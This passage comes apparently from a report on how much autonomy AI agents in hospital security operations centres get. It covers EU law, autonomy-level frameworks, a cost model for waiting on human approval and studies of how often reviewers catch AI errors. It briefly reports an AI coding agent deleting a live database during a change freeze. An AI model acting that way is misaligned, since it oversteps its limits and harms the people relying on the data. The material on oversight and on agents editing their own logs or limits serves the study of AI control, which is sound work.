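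It adopts four conditions from earlier research. The reviewer must have a way to intervene in the system, the information needed to judge the decision, the freedom to override the system in practice, and the intention to oversee it properly. Poland's employment service failed the third condition. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm there sorted job seekers into groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could formally override it, but they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

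A SOC could fail in the same way if its managers treat every refused containment action as a delay the analyst must explain. The EDPS wants organisations to give reviewers enough time and to protect them from punishment for overriding the system. If staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it wants the organisation to presume the system is deciding by itself. When there are many decisions, it accepts checking a sample, but points out that the harm may already have happened before the check.

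Some researchers think the legal tests miss a more basic difference. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, borrow a model from the theory of computation in which a program can pause and put a question to an outside source, here a person. They count a question as real only if different answers can lead to different results, and they don't count stopping the program as a result. On this basis they separate three arrangements:

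- In *trivial monitoring*, the person can only let the program continue or stop it.
- In *endpoint action*, the program asks one real question at the end, and the answer is the outcome.
- In *involved interaction*, the program and the person pass the work back and forth, with several real questions along the way.

An analyst who can only approve or refuse the isolation of a server is doing trivial monitoring, even though a SOC would call this "in the loop". If the software lets the analyst choose between isolating the server, blocking one address and disabling one account, the analyst's role becomes endpoint action. Chiodo and colleagues argue that both Article 22 and Article 14 treat these differences too simply. They consider the power to stop a system an important safeguard, but warn that a person with only that power may end up taking the blame for the machine's faults.

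The more involved arrangements make responsibility harder to assign, since the outcome depends on many small contributions from both people and the AI. They are also too slow for a SOC that has two minutes to contain an attack. They suit investigations and decisions about staff better than isolating a laptop.

### What managers must answer for

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, covers most hospitals of medium size or larger. It doesn't require a person to take part in any particular containment decision. Article 20 requires an organisation's management body to approve its cybersecurity measures, oversee how staff carry them out, and take training. Managers can be liable if the organisation breaks the directive's security requirements. National laws put these duties into effect, so the details, including who can be liable and for what, differ between countries.

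A hospital board therefore can't hand the whole matter to its vendor. If the SOC moves laptop isolation to L3, the board still has to approve the security measures as a whole, but not each isolation or even each change to the action envelope. It would struggle to show that it had overseen those measures if nobody had told it that software was disconnecting machines by itself. The accountable owner can sit below the board, but needs a way to report to it.

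NIS2 also requires an organisation to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The directive doesn't specify whether a hospital is "aware" once its AI has correctly classified an attack but no employee has read the result. Until a court or regulator decides, the safe course is to have the software alert an employee immediately, even at night.

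Rules about the number of approvers are more common in security standards than in law. SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, is binding on US federal agencies for most of their systems. For a European hospital it is advice, unless a contract or an insurer requires it. Two of its controls matter here:

- *Separation of duties* (AC-5) requires an organisation to identify duties that different people should hold and to set access rights accordingly. NIST's example is that staff who administer access should not also administer the audit records.
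- *Dual authorisation* (AC-3(2)) requires two authorised individuals to approve an action before the system carries it out. The organisation chooses the actions.

NIST includes separation of duties in its standard set of controls for systems where a breach would do moderate or high damage. Dual authorisation is an optional addition. The catalogue offers versions of it for changing systems, for deleting backups and for deleting audit records, all of which a ransomware gang would like to do. NIST also warns organisations to consider the risk of waiting for two people when public safety needs an immediate response. (How much protection the second person adds is a separate calculation.)

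Dual authorisation and separation of duties both predate AI agents that can approve things. Dual authorisation calls for two individuals, so one analyst and one agent would not satisfy it on any ordinary reading. Separation of duties is easier to break by accident. If one agent can disable accounts and also edit the log of what it disabled, the organisation has combined two jobs that it would not give to one employee.

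### What cyber agencies advise

Australian government guidance of 27 May 2026 deals directly with AI in cyber defence. Though advisory, it is more specific about containment than any of the EU laws. It recommends human approval for actions that have a high impact or change the state of a system, and limits autonomous actions to those that are narrow, approved in advance and reversible. During recovery, a person should approve destructive or irreversible steps, such as rolling back data. Under the guidance, people remain accountable for the outcome.

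These recommendations partly conflict. Isolating a laptop changes its state, which points to L2, but it is also narrow and reversible, which points to L3. The more natural reading is that prior approval of the limits can replace approval of each action if the action is easy to undo and has low impact. Isolating the server that stores X-ray images might be just as easy for the IT team to undo, but a surgeon who needs an image at that moment would not consider the impact low.

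The Australian advice is stricter for AI agents because agents can start and carry out work with less human involvement. It refers organisations to separate guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, and recommends tight governance, clear limits and strong human oversight. It also recommends testing how the defence would continue if the AI failed or an attacker took it over. An organisation that has dismissed its operators may find this last recommendation the hardest to follow.

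The table applies these rules to four decisions at the invented hospital group, assuming that it is in the EU.

| Decision | Must a person decide? | How many? | Rule and status | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an office laptop | No, if the action is narrow, approved in advance and reversible | None for each isolation | NIS2 makes the board oversee the security measures (binding); Australian guidance supports the limits (advice) | Whether "state-changing" in the guidance includes a brief isolation |
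| Isolate the X-ray image server | Not under a general EU rule, but Australian guidance recommends approval | At least one under the guidance; two if the hospital adopts dual authorisation | NIS2 (binding); Australian guidance and NIST AC-3(2) (advice) | Whether AI built into a medical device would be high-risk |
| Suspend a nurse's account | Yes, if the effect on her is significant and no exception applies | One, with the authority and competence to change the decision | GDPR Article 22 (binding now) | How long a lock must last to be significant, and how much an analyst may rely on a score |
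| Act on a watchlist match from a face-recognition camera | Yes, if the camera is lawful at all | Two, who verify the match separately | AI Act Article 14(5) (binding from 2 December 2027, later for some existing systems) | Whether the second person may see the first one's answer |

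## Sort decisions by what happens if the AI is wrong

The law lets the hospital group automate most of its containment, so the group has to decide for itself which actions need a person. The difficulty of a decision is a poor measure of the harm a mistake would do. Telling an attack from an odd burst of logins can take skill, but a wrong answer does little harm if a laptop loses its connection for 20 minutes. Deleting a mailbox takes no skill, but the mail may be impossible to recover. Mohsin and colleagues let the complexity of a task influence how far the AI may act alone, whereas Ghanem looks mainly at the consequences of a wrong action.

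### Five properties of an action

Ghanem rates each kind of action on five properties. One is *consequence*, which is how severe the harm would be if the action were a mistake. Isolating an office laptop stops one person from working, while isolating the server that holds patient records stops every ward from reading them.

*Reversibility* is whether, and how quickly, someone can undo the action. Ghanem considers it the most important of the five, because a mistake that people can undo is only a setback. In a 2025 trial, an AI coding agent deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes. The data was recoverable only because the platform had kept a snapshot.

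*Time-criticality* compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the review takes longer, a person cannot approve the action in time, and the organisation must either allow it at L3 or not automate it. Ghanem's definition leaves out the time an alert spends in the queue, and Prophet Security found a median wait of 23 minutes before an analyst picked one up. A 10-minute review would bring the total to 33 minutes, which is longer than criminals' average breakout time of 29 minutes.

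*Verifiability* is whether something independent of the AI can check the result. Fixed tests, such as a test suite that runs on a server after a patch, do this best. A second AI model counts as independent only if measurements show that it doesn't tend to miss the same errors as the first.

A decision has *adversarial exposure* if an attacker can influence what the AI sees, or if the resulting action changes the defences themselves, for example by altering a detection threshold. Exposure is high for most SOC work. An attacker who learns that ten failed logins lock an account could make a hospital's security software lock out every doctor in its emergency department.

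### From five properties to a maximum level

Ghanem's rule converts these ratings into the highest autonomy level an action may have. The accountable owner decides what counts as "high" or "low" and records that decision. Ghanem defines time-criticality as the available time divided by the review time, so urgent decisions score low, but Ghanem confusingly labels them "high". In the table, "urgent" means that review would take longer than the time available.

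| Highest level | Conditions | Examples from Ghanem |
|---|---|---|
| L4 | Undoing is automatic and fast, the consequence is low, a good independent check exists, and exposure is low | Merging duplicate alerts; searching for software flaws on an isolated test system |
| L3 | The action is urgent and is either easy to undo or easy to check; or it meets all the L4 conditions but one | Blocking an address for a limited time; trying a tested patch on a few machines first |
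| L2 | The consequence is high or the action is hard to undo, and there is time for an informed review | Isolating a production system that has no automatic way back; running test attacks against live systems |
| L1 | No good independent check exists, and either the consequence or the exposure is high | Interpreting odd behaviour in an industrial control system when an attacker may have shaped the AI's idea of normal |

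An urgent action that is hard to undo and hard to check doesn't qualify for L3. If it also can't wait for approval, Ghanem says the AI may not take it.

Some decisions stay with people regardless of the ratings. Ghanem lists changes to what a system must do, changes to an action envelope, acceptance of the remaining risk, retraining or replacing a model, switching off a security control, and signing off an incident. Most of these alter the conditions under which the AI works, and an envelope would not really limit an agent that could widen it. These decisions also come up far less often than containment, so having people make them takes little of the analysts' time.

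The rule is less clear about the cases a hospital would care about most. Isolating the patient-records server qualifies for L3 because it is urgent and a technician can reconnect the server quickly. The urgent route to L3 has no condition about consequences. Ghanem's general definition of L3 does restrict it to actions with bounded consequences, but the owner has to decide what the bound is.

Isolating an office laptop qualifies for L3, but it also meets the conditions for L1 if no good independent check exists, because an attacker can shape the evidence. Ghanem doesn't say which level takes precedence. Always choosing the lower one would return most containment decisions to people, since attackers can shape much of what a SOC looks at. Ghanem's own examples allow L3 for isolating a production machine if automatic restoration exists and has been tested, so tested restoration can apparently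 justify L3 even when an attacker can shape the evidence.

Ghanem presents this as a conceptual framework and reports no experiment that tests it. The framework also doesn't cover equipment that acts on the physical world, so the hospital group shouldn't use it to decide whether software may disconnect an infusion pump.

### A record of what the AI may do

A year after the hospital group applies such a rule, someone will need to know what the group decided and why. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) proposes a table with one row for each workflow in which an AI's mistake would be costly or hard to reverse. Each row records how far the AI may act alone, who is accountable for it, the remaining risk and the safeguard against that risk. The row also includes an expiry date and a *gate*, the point where a person approves, overrides or rolls back an action. When a row expires, any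 permission above L2 drops to L2 until the accountable person renews it based on the AI's record.

Zeltser's levels also run from L0 to L4 and mean much the same as Ghanem's, but the same agent can have different levels for five classes of action: Read, Write, Send, Spend and Delete. For example, an agent that removes phishing emails might read mailboxes at L4 but delete messages only at L2.

An action is a Write if the AI can undo every change in the same system with the permissions it already has. Otherwise, it is a Delete. Restoring from a backup doesn't count as undoing, because the backup may be missing or out of date. The coding agent's database deletion was therefore a Delete, even though the data was recovered. Isolating a machine is a Write, but killing a suspicious program is a Delete because it destroys the contents of the program's memory, which may be the only evidence of what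 the attacker did.

Zeltser's example row for isolating machines, which uses invented values, starts at L2. An analyst approves each isolation, and a more senior responder approves any that involves a server or more than five workstations. Once isolations have been accurate for a quarter, the AI may isolate up to five workstations per incident by itself when the detection is high-confidence. Two false isolations in a quarter are grounds for returning to L2.

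That threshold would not work at the hospital group. Microsoft reports 99% precision for its own software. At that rate, if all 240 of the group's daily proposals were isolations, two or three would be wrong each day, and the AI would lose its permission on the first day. A large SOC should set the trigger as a share of isolations rather than a count.

Zeltser decides where to put the gate based on how much damage a mistake could do and whether someone can undo it before the damage spreads. The AI then earns more autonomy through its track record. This works well alongside Ghanem's rule, which can set a limit on autonomy before the AI has any record. The matrix then records how much autonomy the AI has earned within that limit.

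Both depend on a judgement of what is reversible, and experts disagree even about isolating a machine. In *SENTINEL-RL*, Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026) describe an experimental SOC agent that may quarantine a mailbox by itself but needs a person's approval to disconnect a machine, which they class as irreversible. Zeltser classes the same action as reversible. They may mean different things by "reversible", since reconnecting a server doesn't undo the effects on the wards of an hour without it. For a decision like this, the hospital group needs to estimate how much harm the interruption would do.

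### When to act before a person answers

Suppose the AI raises an alarm and proposes an action. It can act immediately, or it can wait for a reviewer. Four quantities determine which has the lower expected cost:

- *p* is the chance that the alarm is real.
- *D* is the harm that waiting causes if the alarm is real.
- *W* is the cost of the action if the alarm is false.
- *c* is the reviewer's catch rate, here the share of the AI's wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects.

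If the AI acts immediately, the only loss comes from false alarms, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*.

If the AI waits for the reviewer, a real alarm results in a loss of *D*. A false alarm results in no loss if the reviewer catches it and a loss of *W* if the reviewer doesn't. The expected loss from waiting is therefore *pD* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*W*.

Acting is better when its expected cost is lower. Subtracting (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*W* from both sides leaves a short test. The AI should act if

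*pD* > *c*(1 − *p*)*W*.

The left side is the expected harm from the delay, and the right side is the expected harm the reviewer prevents. If the reviewer catches no errors, *c* is zero and waiting has no benefit, however harmful a wrong action would be.

An alarm at the hospital group might have *p* = 0.7 and *D* = $40,000 (all amounts here are invented). The expected cost of the delay is then 0.7 × $40,000, or $28,000. If the action is to isolate a laptop and a wrong isolation costs $300, even a perfect reviewer would save only 0.3 × $300, or $90, so the AI should act.

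If wrongly isolating the patient-records server costs $150,000, a perfect reviewer would save $45,000. Waiting for approval is better only if the reviewer's catch rate is above 28,000 ÷ 45,000, or about 0.62. A hospital that has never measured its reviewers' catch rate can't tell whether requiring approval for this server reduces or increases its expected losses.

The test assumes that the reviewer never rejects a real alarm, which is generous. Suppose the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of real alarms, and each error costs $400,000 because the attack continues. The average cost of waiting on a real alarm then rises from $40,000 to $58,000. Waiting for approval on the server now makes sense only if the catch rate is above about 0.90, so a reviewer who passed the original test could fail this one.

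The test also leaves out the analyst's time, though reviewing all 240 daily proposals at 10 minutes each would take 40 of the group's 69 analyst hours. It assumes that immediate action prevents all of the harm *D*, and that a wrong action costs the same whether the AI takes it alone or after approval. It also expresses everything in money, which is awkward when a wrong action leads to a patient getting the wrong drug. Legal duties still apply whatever the test's result, so even a low-cost account suspension may need a person if it seriously affects a nurse.

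*D* depends on how quickly the reviewer answers. Vallabhaneni and colleagues' system shows the analyst an explained recommendation in a median of 6.3 seconds, so nearly all of the delay with such a system comes from the person. If the hospital group kept someone ready to answer server alarms and this halved *D* to $20,000, waiting would be worthwhile at any catch rate above 0.31. Adding a reviewer who is slow to respond would raise *D* and the catch rate needed to justify waiting.

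### What organisations allow

Most organisations still report that a person approves what the AI does. The earlier figures of 14% for independent action and 70% for approval come from Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). In the same survey, 18% of chief information security officers reported independent action, compared with 9% of threat analysts. Darktrace suspects that leaders overestimate how advanced their organisations are. It is also possible that some analysts don't know about every automatic action.

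Darktrace later wrote that 86% do not allow AI to take "even small remediation actions" without human oversight, but the survey question didn't mention small actions.

Written rules are less common than approval. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 41% of organisations use generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy, while 39% use it informally with no policy. Even the 41% may have no rule about containment, because the question also covered tasks such as analysing logs and writing code. In the same survey, 50% of security leaders but only 36% of practitioners reported a formal programme for managing AI risk, and a limit on the AI's authority does little if the analysts on duty don't know about it.

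Other surveys give much higher figures for autonomy, often because they measured something else. In Ivanti's *Adopting Agentic AI is a Priority for 87% of Security Teams* (2026), 77% of security professionals expressed "at least some comfort" with AI acting without human review, which is far from permitting it. Torq's *2026 AI SOC Leadership Report Highlights* (2026) shows the gap within one survey, where 92% were confident in AI for containment but only 37% used it for that. In that survey, 72% were also comfortable with autonomous AI for alerts of medium severity or below, and just 3% wanted a person to approve everything.

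Respondents also report more automation when asked about risk levels. Prophet Security found that 30% let AI carry out low-risk actions automatically and another 13% extended this to medium-risk ones. The combined 43% is about three times Darktrace's figure, although none of Prophet Security's respondents allowed full autonomy without supervision.

Some surveys cover more than the SOC. Snyk's *The End of Human Speed Security* reports that half of security leaders say AI already acts without direct human review, but this includes AI in software development and other business work. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* describes a Cloud Security Alliance survey that also covered agents across the whole enterprise. In that survey, 53% of organisations let agents run autonomously on low-risk tasks and 13% had fully autonomous deployments. SecurityInfoWatch's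 *AI-driven threats push CISOs toward machine-led security, Kai finds* reports on another survey, in which 32% of security chiefs at large companies permitted automated remediation. It gives that figure alongside others on fixing known vulnerabilities, which ordinary scripts can also do.

Mitra's *Building a Trusted Autonomous SOC Beyond Human Scale* cites research in which 56% of organisations believed they could have a fully autonomous SOC within three years, and 84% described what they do now as AI-assisted or AI-augmented.

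Vendors ran or published most of these surveys, and they have an interest in the results. A buyer who sees high figures may conclude that competitors have already automated. Low figures can also help vendors, as when Darktrace follows its 86% with an argument that human approval delays the response and recreates the backlog AI is meant to clear. The SANS Institute discloses that even its survey had 14 corporate sponsors, including Google and Microsoft. Darktrace's 14% and Prophet Security's 43% come closest to measuring permission inside a SOC, and much of the difference between them is probably due to wording.

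### How the sorting goes wrong

Each action in a workflow needs its own level, although vendors tend to describe their products as if one level covered the whole workflow. Suppose the hospital group has a workflow called "contain an infected laptop", in which the agent reads the logs, isolates the machine, kills the suspicious program, disables the user's account and emails an outside supplier. If the group sets the workflow to L3 because isolation is easy to undo, it also lets the agent destroy evidence, lock out a nurse and send messages that nobody can recall. If it sets the workflow to L2 because killing the program can destroy evidence, analysts will spend their time approving log searches.

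Rating each action separately avoids both problems, but the software has to support it. Zeltser warns that few products can hold one class of action for approval while another runs automatically. The group should test for this before buying. If neither the product nor a manual check can enforce a level, Zeltser recommends lowering the permission to one the organisation can enforce. Scripts need extra care because a single script can read, send and delete. When nobody can predict what a script will do, a person should inspect it and approve each run.

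Rating actions one at a time can also understate the harm when many of them share a cause. One faulty detection rule might isolate 80 laptops in a minute. At $300 each, that would cost $24,000. If all 80 are in the same emergency department, the cost is much higher because no colleague has a working machine to lend. Zeltser's limit of five workstations per incident guards against this, and the estimate of *W* should also allow for errors that share a cause.

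Guessed probabilities are harder to fix. For a given kind of alarm, *p* is the precision, the share of such alarms that turn out to be real. Bromiley reports that only 37% of practitioners track precision, and Prophet Security found that 19% rely on accuracy figures from their vendor. A vendor's figure may be correct but not apply to the buyer, because precision depends on how common attacks are.

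For example, Vallabhaneni and colleagues' system had a precision of 0.91 on eight days of data from one laboratory's network, or about ten real alarms for every false one. On a network with a tenth as many attacks and the same number of false alarms, its precision would fall to about 0.5.

A bad enough guess at *p* changes even the easy laptop decision. With *D* at $40,000 and *W* at $300, acting beats waiting for a perfect reviewer whenever *p* is above about 0.7%, and 70% is far above that. But if true attacks were as rare at the hospital group as in the SOC that Yang and colleagues measured, the group would have one about every eight days. Even if every attack led to a proposal, only about 0.05% of the 240 daily proposals would be real. Waiting would then be better if the reviewer's catch rate were above about 0.07. The group therefore can't have 240 proposals a day, attacks that rare,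 and an average *p* of 0.7 all at once.

The server decision changes with much smaller errors, as the table shows for the same invented costs.

| Chance that the alarm is real | Expected cost of the delay | Most a reviewer could save | Wait for the reviewer if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $20,000 | $75,000 | the catch rate is above 0.27 |
| 0.6 | $24,000 | $60,000 | the catch rate is above 0.40 |
| 0.7 | $28,000 | $45,000 | the catch rate is above 0.62 |
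| 0.8 | $32,000 | $30,000 | never |

The group can estimate *p* by counting past cases, but it needs a lot of them. If 35 of the last 50 server alarms were real, the best estimate of *p* is 0.7, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.81. The group should wait for a reviewer who catches only a third of the AI's mistakes if *p* is 0.56, but shouldn't wait even for a perfect reviewer if it is 0.81.

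A hospital may never collect 50 alarms about its patient-records server, so it would do better to look for an action that costs less when wrong. It might disconnect the server from the internet while keeping the wards' access. If a mistake cost $5,000 and the action prevented the same harm, acting immediately would be right whenever *p* was above about 0.11, even if the reviewer were perfect.

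## Check whether a human reviewer catches the AI's errors

In the invented example, the hospital group should wait for a reviewer before isolating its patient-records server only if the reviewer's catch rate is above 0.62. The group can't assume that its analysts would reach that rate, because seeing an AI's verdict changes how people judge a case. The most direct measurement of that effect comes from research on phishing, the use of emails that trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files.

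### A trial with planted errors

Microsoft has an AI agent that sorts the suspicious emails employees report. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested it with 167 professional analysts from outside the company. The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which expert graders judged 11 to be malicious. Each analyst worked through a queue of 25 emails, and chance decided which of three groups they joined:

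- The *control* group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI.
- The *aware* group (56 analysts) saw the emails that the agent considered malicious first, along with its verdict and a short explanation for every email.
- The *blind* group (59 analysts) saw the emails in the same kind of order as the aware group but didn't know that an AI had chosen it.

The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono had to plant errors to test whether people would catch them. To create a miss, Bono changed the verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and attached an explanation that suited a harmless email of the same kind. Each queue contained one planted miss, one planted false alarm, and 23 emails with correct verdicts, of which 4 were malicious and 19 harmless.

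This gave the agent 80% precision and 80% recall (the share of malicious emails it found). Bono says these figures are close to Microsoft's own measurements on large samples. He told the aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its other verdicts were correct. Analysts who made an honest attempt earned between $35 and $85, depending on speed and accuracy.

With the agent's help, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure assumes the agent makes no errors and about 12% of emails are malicious, as in the original set. With the planted errors and 20% of emails malicious, they found 3.1 times as many. Both figures assume that analysts look only at the emails the agent flags and that the agent closes the rest by itself, as Microsoft's product does. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to this shorter queue and 17% to the verdicts and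 explanations.

The aware group judged the whole queue, including the emails the agent had cleared, so their answers could be compared with the control group's.

| What the agent did | Analysts' answer | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged a malicious email | Malicious (correct) | 88% | 82% |
| Flagged a harmless email (planted) | Malicious (wrong) | 54% | 48% |
| Cleared a harmless email | Not malicious (correct) | 86% | 65% |
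| Cleared a malicious email (planted) | Not malicious (wrong) | 46% | 17% |

Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts. The evidence supports this, since chance could easily explain the small differences in the first two rows, and the aware group spent about 50% longer on malicious emails than the control group. But analysts can avoid rubber-stamping and still miss too many errors. The aware group caught only 46% of the agent's false alarms, well short of the 62% the server decision required.

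They also rejected 12% of the real attacks that the agent had flagged. The server example assumed 5%, and at 12% even a reviewer who caught every false alarm would cost the hospital group more than the reviewer saved. These rates come from phishing emails and may not carry over to server alarms, but they are a reason to measure how often the group's own reviewers make these errors before relying on them.

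The agent's "not malicious" verdicts had a much larger effect. Analysts who saw them caught 54% of the planted misses, compared with 83% in the control group. This looks like automation bias, although the verdicts also helped analysts clear more of the harmless emails. The verdicts seem to have made analysts readier to clear any email, rather than much worse at telling malicious emails from harmless ones.

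### Whether people should review what the agent clears

Bono argues that analysts shouldn't spend time on emails the agent has cleared, because they mostly agree with the agent. To test this, suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 120 of them malicious, and the agent has 80% precision and 80% recall. It flags 120 emails, of which 96 are malicious. It clears the other 880, of which 24 are malicious.

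If analysts review only the flagged emails, they confirm about 84 of the 96 attacks among them. Another 36 attacks get through, 12 because an analyst overruled the agent and 24 because the agent cleared them and nobody checked. The table uses the rates from the trial to show what reviewing the cleared emails would add.

| Review of the 880 cleared emails | Malicious emails found, out of 24 | Harmless emails wrongly flagged, out of 856 | Analyst hours |
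|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewers see the agent's verdict | 13 | 120 | 26 |
| Reviewers don't see it | 20 | 300 | 35 |

Bono's table labels its times as seconds per email, but they add up only as minutes, so the hours here are calculated from minutes. For the aware group, the table gives 2.8 for a malicious email, 1.8 for a harmless one and 50.5 for the "full corpus". At those rates, five malicious emails and 20 harmless ones take 50 minutes, so 50.5 must be the time for the whole queue. At 1.8 minutes each, 880 emails take about 26 hours. At the control group's 2.4 minutes per harmless email, they take about 35 hours.

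Even reviewers who see the agent's verdict find more than half of the attacks it missed, so the review is useful. Each attack they find takes about two hours of reviewing. Analysts defer to the agent, but that is at least as good a reason to hide its verdict as to cancel the review. Hiding the verdict raises the number of missed attacks they find from 13 to 20 and slightly reduces the reviewing time for each one.

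Hiding the verdict also produces 300 false alarms instead of 120. If each took 10 minutes to deal with (an invented figure), they would take 50 hours instead of 20. The total time per attack found would then be about 4.3 hours with the verdict hidden and 3.5 hours with it visible. An organisation should hide the verdict if it can dismiss false alarms quickly, but otherwise it may do better to show it.

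At the invented salary of $100,000 a year, 3.5 hours of an analyst's time costs about $170. IBM estimates that an average breach costs $4.88 million, so the review would pay for itself if about one missed email in 29,000 led to a breach of that size. The real risk per email is unknown. At least one employee has already found each email in the queue suspicious, but colleagues who received the same message may have trusted it.

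The case for reviewing gets weaker as the agent improves. If its recall were 95%, the cleared emails would include only 6 malicious ones, and reviewers who saw the verdict would spend about 8 hours for each one they found, not counting time spent on false alarms. At 99%, they would spend about 39 hours. Bono's advice is therefore reasonable for a very accurate agent, but the trial doesn't show that Microsoft's agent is that accurate. It classified all 11 malicious emails correctly, but an agent with 80% recall would do the same about one time in twelve.

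Bono also concludes that the productivity gains did not reduce protection. With the planted errors and no review of the cleared emails, the aware group and the agent together found 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for analysts working alone. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates the drop at 4 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. But a trial this small could easily miss a real drop, and the estimate is slightly larger than the 3-point difference Bono had suggested as acceptable.

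### How far to trust the trial

The gap for missed attacks is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Each analyst saw only one planted miss, so the 46% comes from 56 judgements and the 17% from 52. By a rough calculation, the true gap could be anywhere from 12 to 46 percentage points.

Some of the aware group's extra misses could come from tiredness, or from having just read several obvious attacks, rather than from the verdicts, because that group always saw the cleared emails after the flagged ones. The control group saw all the emails in random order. The blind group had the same order as the aware group but no verdicts, so its miss rate would help separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono's table of agreement with the agent leaves that group out.

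The planted misses were also emails that the agent had originally recognised as malicious. Emails that really fool an agent are probably harder for people to catch too. If so, both groups would miss more of them, and 13 and 20 would be high estimates.

The setting was also artificial in other ways: the analysts judged another company's mail with an unfamiliar agent for about an hour, and part of their pay depended on speed. Months of experience with an agent could teach people where it fails or make them trust it more. Bono also excluded 13 people who scored below 40%, though this did not change the overall findings.

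Bono works for Microsoft, and the paper recommends the design that Microsoft's product already uses. That is a reason to check the recommendation against the numbers, though Bono deserves credit for reporting the 46% at all.

### What analysts change in daily work

Banstola and colleagues at the University of South Florida observed real work for longer, but they planted no errors and had no control group. They compared the agent's drafts with the reports that analysts filed on 108 tickets. Six analysts used the agent, and three of them handled 100 of the tickets. The analysts reused at least some of the agent's text on 91% of tickets but kept its verdict on only 67%.

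These analysts were clearly willing to disagree with the agent, but almost always by judging an alert less serious than it had. Of the 40 alerts the agent called uncertain, they closed 26 as harmless and raised only 2 to malicious. They often had good reason, since 15 of the 26 involved a tunnelling service, which looks suspicious in a log but is ordinary for a student to run on a university network. The analysts also lowered 8 of the agent's 30 malicious verdicts, and they never added a stronger action than the one it had proposed.

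The published counts imply that the analysts kept all 38 of the agent's "benign" verdicts. The agent may have been right every time, but the counts would look the same if the analysts had deferred to it, as Bono's analysts did. Nobody reinvestigated the tickets to find out, so the study can't provide a catch rate.

It does show how analysts catch some errors. In one ticket, the agent named a suspicious web address that wasn't in the alert or any search result. The invented address looked like a real finding in the draft, and the analyst caught it only by asking where it had come from. In another, the agent reported malware on a computer because the alert's reference notes linked to an example of that malware. Both errors made a harmless situation look worse, so neither shows whether analysts would catch an attack the agent missed.

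Banstola and colleagues find it reassuring that analysts distrusted the drafts until they could check them. In the first four weeks, analysts used the agent on only three of the tickets in the study. The researchers then added screenshots, which the language model could not invent, of the pages where the agent had looked things up. Use grew over the following weeks, reaching 65% of all tickets in the busiest week. A screenshot proves what a search returned, but not that the agent searched in the right place.

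The reported time saving was 30% to 50%, based partly on the analysts' estimates of how long tickets took by hand. One of the three main users took a median of 20.6 minutes with the agent, compared with an estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket without it, though the recorded time included interruptions. Towards the end, one analyst told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Analysts chose which tickets to use the agent on, and only experienced analysts had access, so less experienced staff might have caught fewer errors.

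That kind of dependence worried the 25 practitioners, from 17 organisations, whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed. Of five risks of using language models in a SOC, they rated over-reliance highest, ahead of invented facts, bias, leaked data and declining performance over time. A few admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. One manager said someone could skip a review because the tool had been working well, then skip it again, until the model was making more of the decisions without anyone noticing.

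Some practitioners thought only experts could reliably spot a model's errors, while others saw the models as most useful to junior staff. If both are right, a SOC that uses AI to replace senior analysts with cheaper junior ones will save money but lose the people best able to check the AI's work.

The interviews show practitioners' fears but don't measure how often reviews fail. The participants already used language models, and the researchers had put over-reliance on the list of risks. Still, the participants' accounts of their safeguards were not encouraging. Nearly all of them suggested giving the model access to the organisation's own documents to reduce errors, but only one reported doing it.

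### How often the AI misses an attack

A weak reviewer does less harm if the AI rarely makes mistakes. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI agents make mistakes by replaying four days of recorded network activity that included an attack. They gave the agents 1,247 alerts, one at a time, and 225 of these were related to the attack. Each agent had to search the records for more evidence, then dismiss the alert or escalate it to an analyst.

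In tests of five common designs for an AI agent that triages security alerts, every design missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%. The agents often mistook an empty search for a sign of safety. When their searches returned nothing, four of the five dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts.

Asking the model to review its own work made the results worse. One method of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. The reviewing model had access to the original reasoning and usually reinterpreted the same evidence instead of finding more.

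Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system that splits the work among three roles. An investigator gathers evidence through a search tool and commits to a verdict. A challenger, which can't see the investigator's private reasoning, looks for weaknesses in the verdict. A judge then decides, and needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed only 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. It cost about 11 cents per alert.

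AIDA's drop in missed attacks seems to come mainly from a better first investigation, while the challenger and judge reduced false alarms. The judge overturned the investigator 31 times and was right every time, but all 31 cases were false alarms, so it never caught an attack that the investigator had dismissed. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the investigator working alone found the same share of attacks as the whole system. A SOC that wants a second AI to catch wrongly closed alerts would need other evidence that this works.

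The test was also narrow, because two detection rules for web servers produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts. All the main results used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, so current models would probably do better with the simpler methods. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models on 135 alert-triage scenarios and 25 full investigations, and found rapid progress. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did significantly better than earlier models, especially on complex tasks. Both benchmarks tested AI working alone, so neither shows how many of the remaining errors a person would catch.

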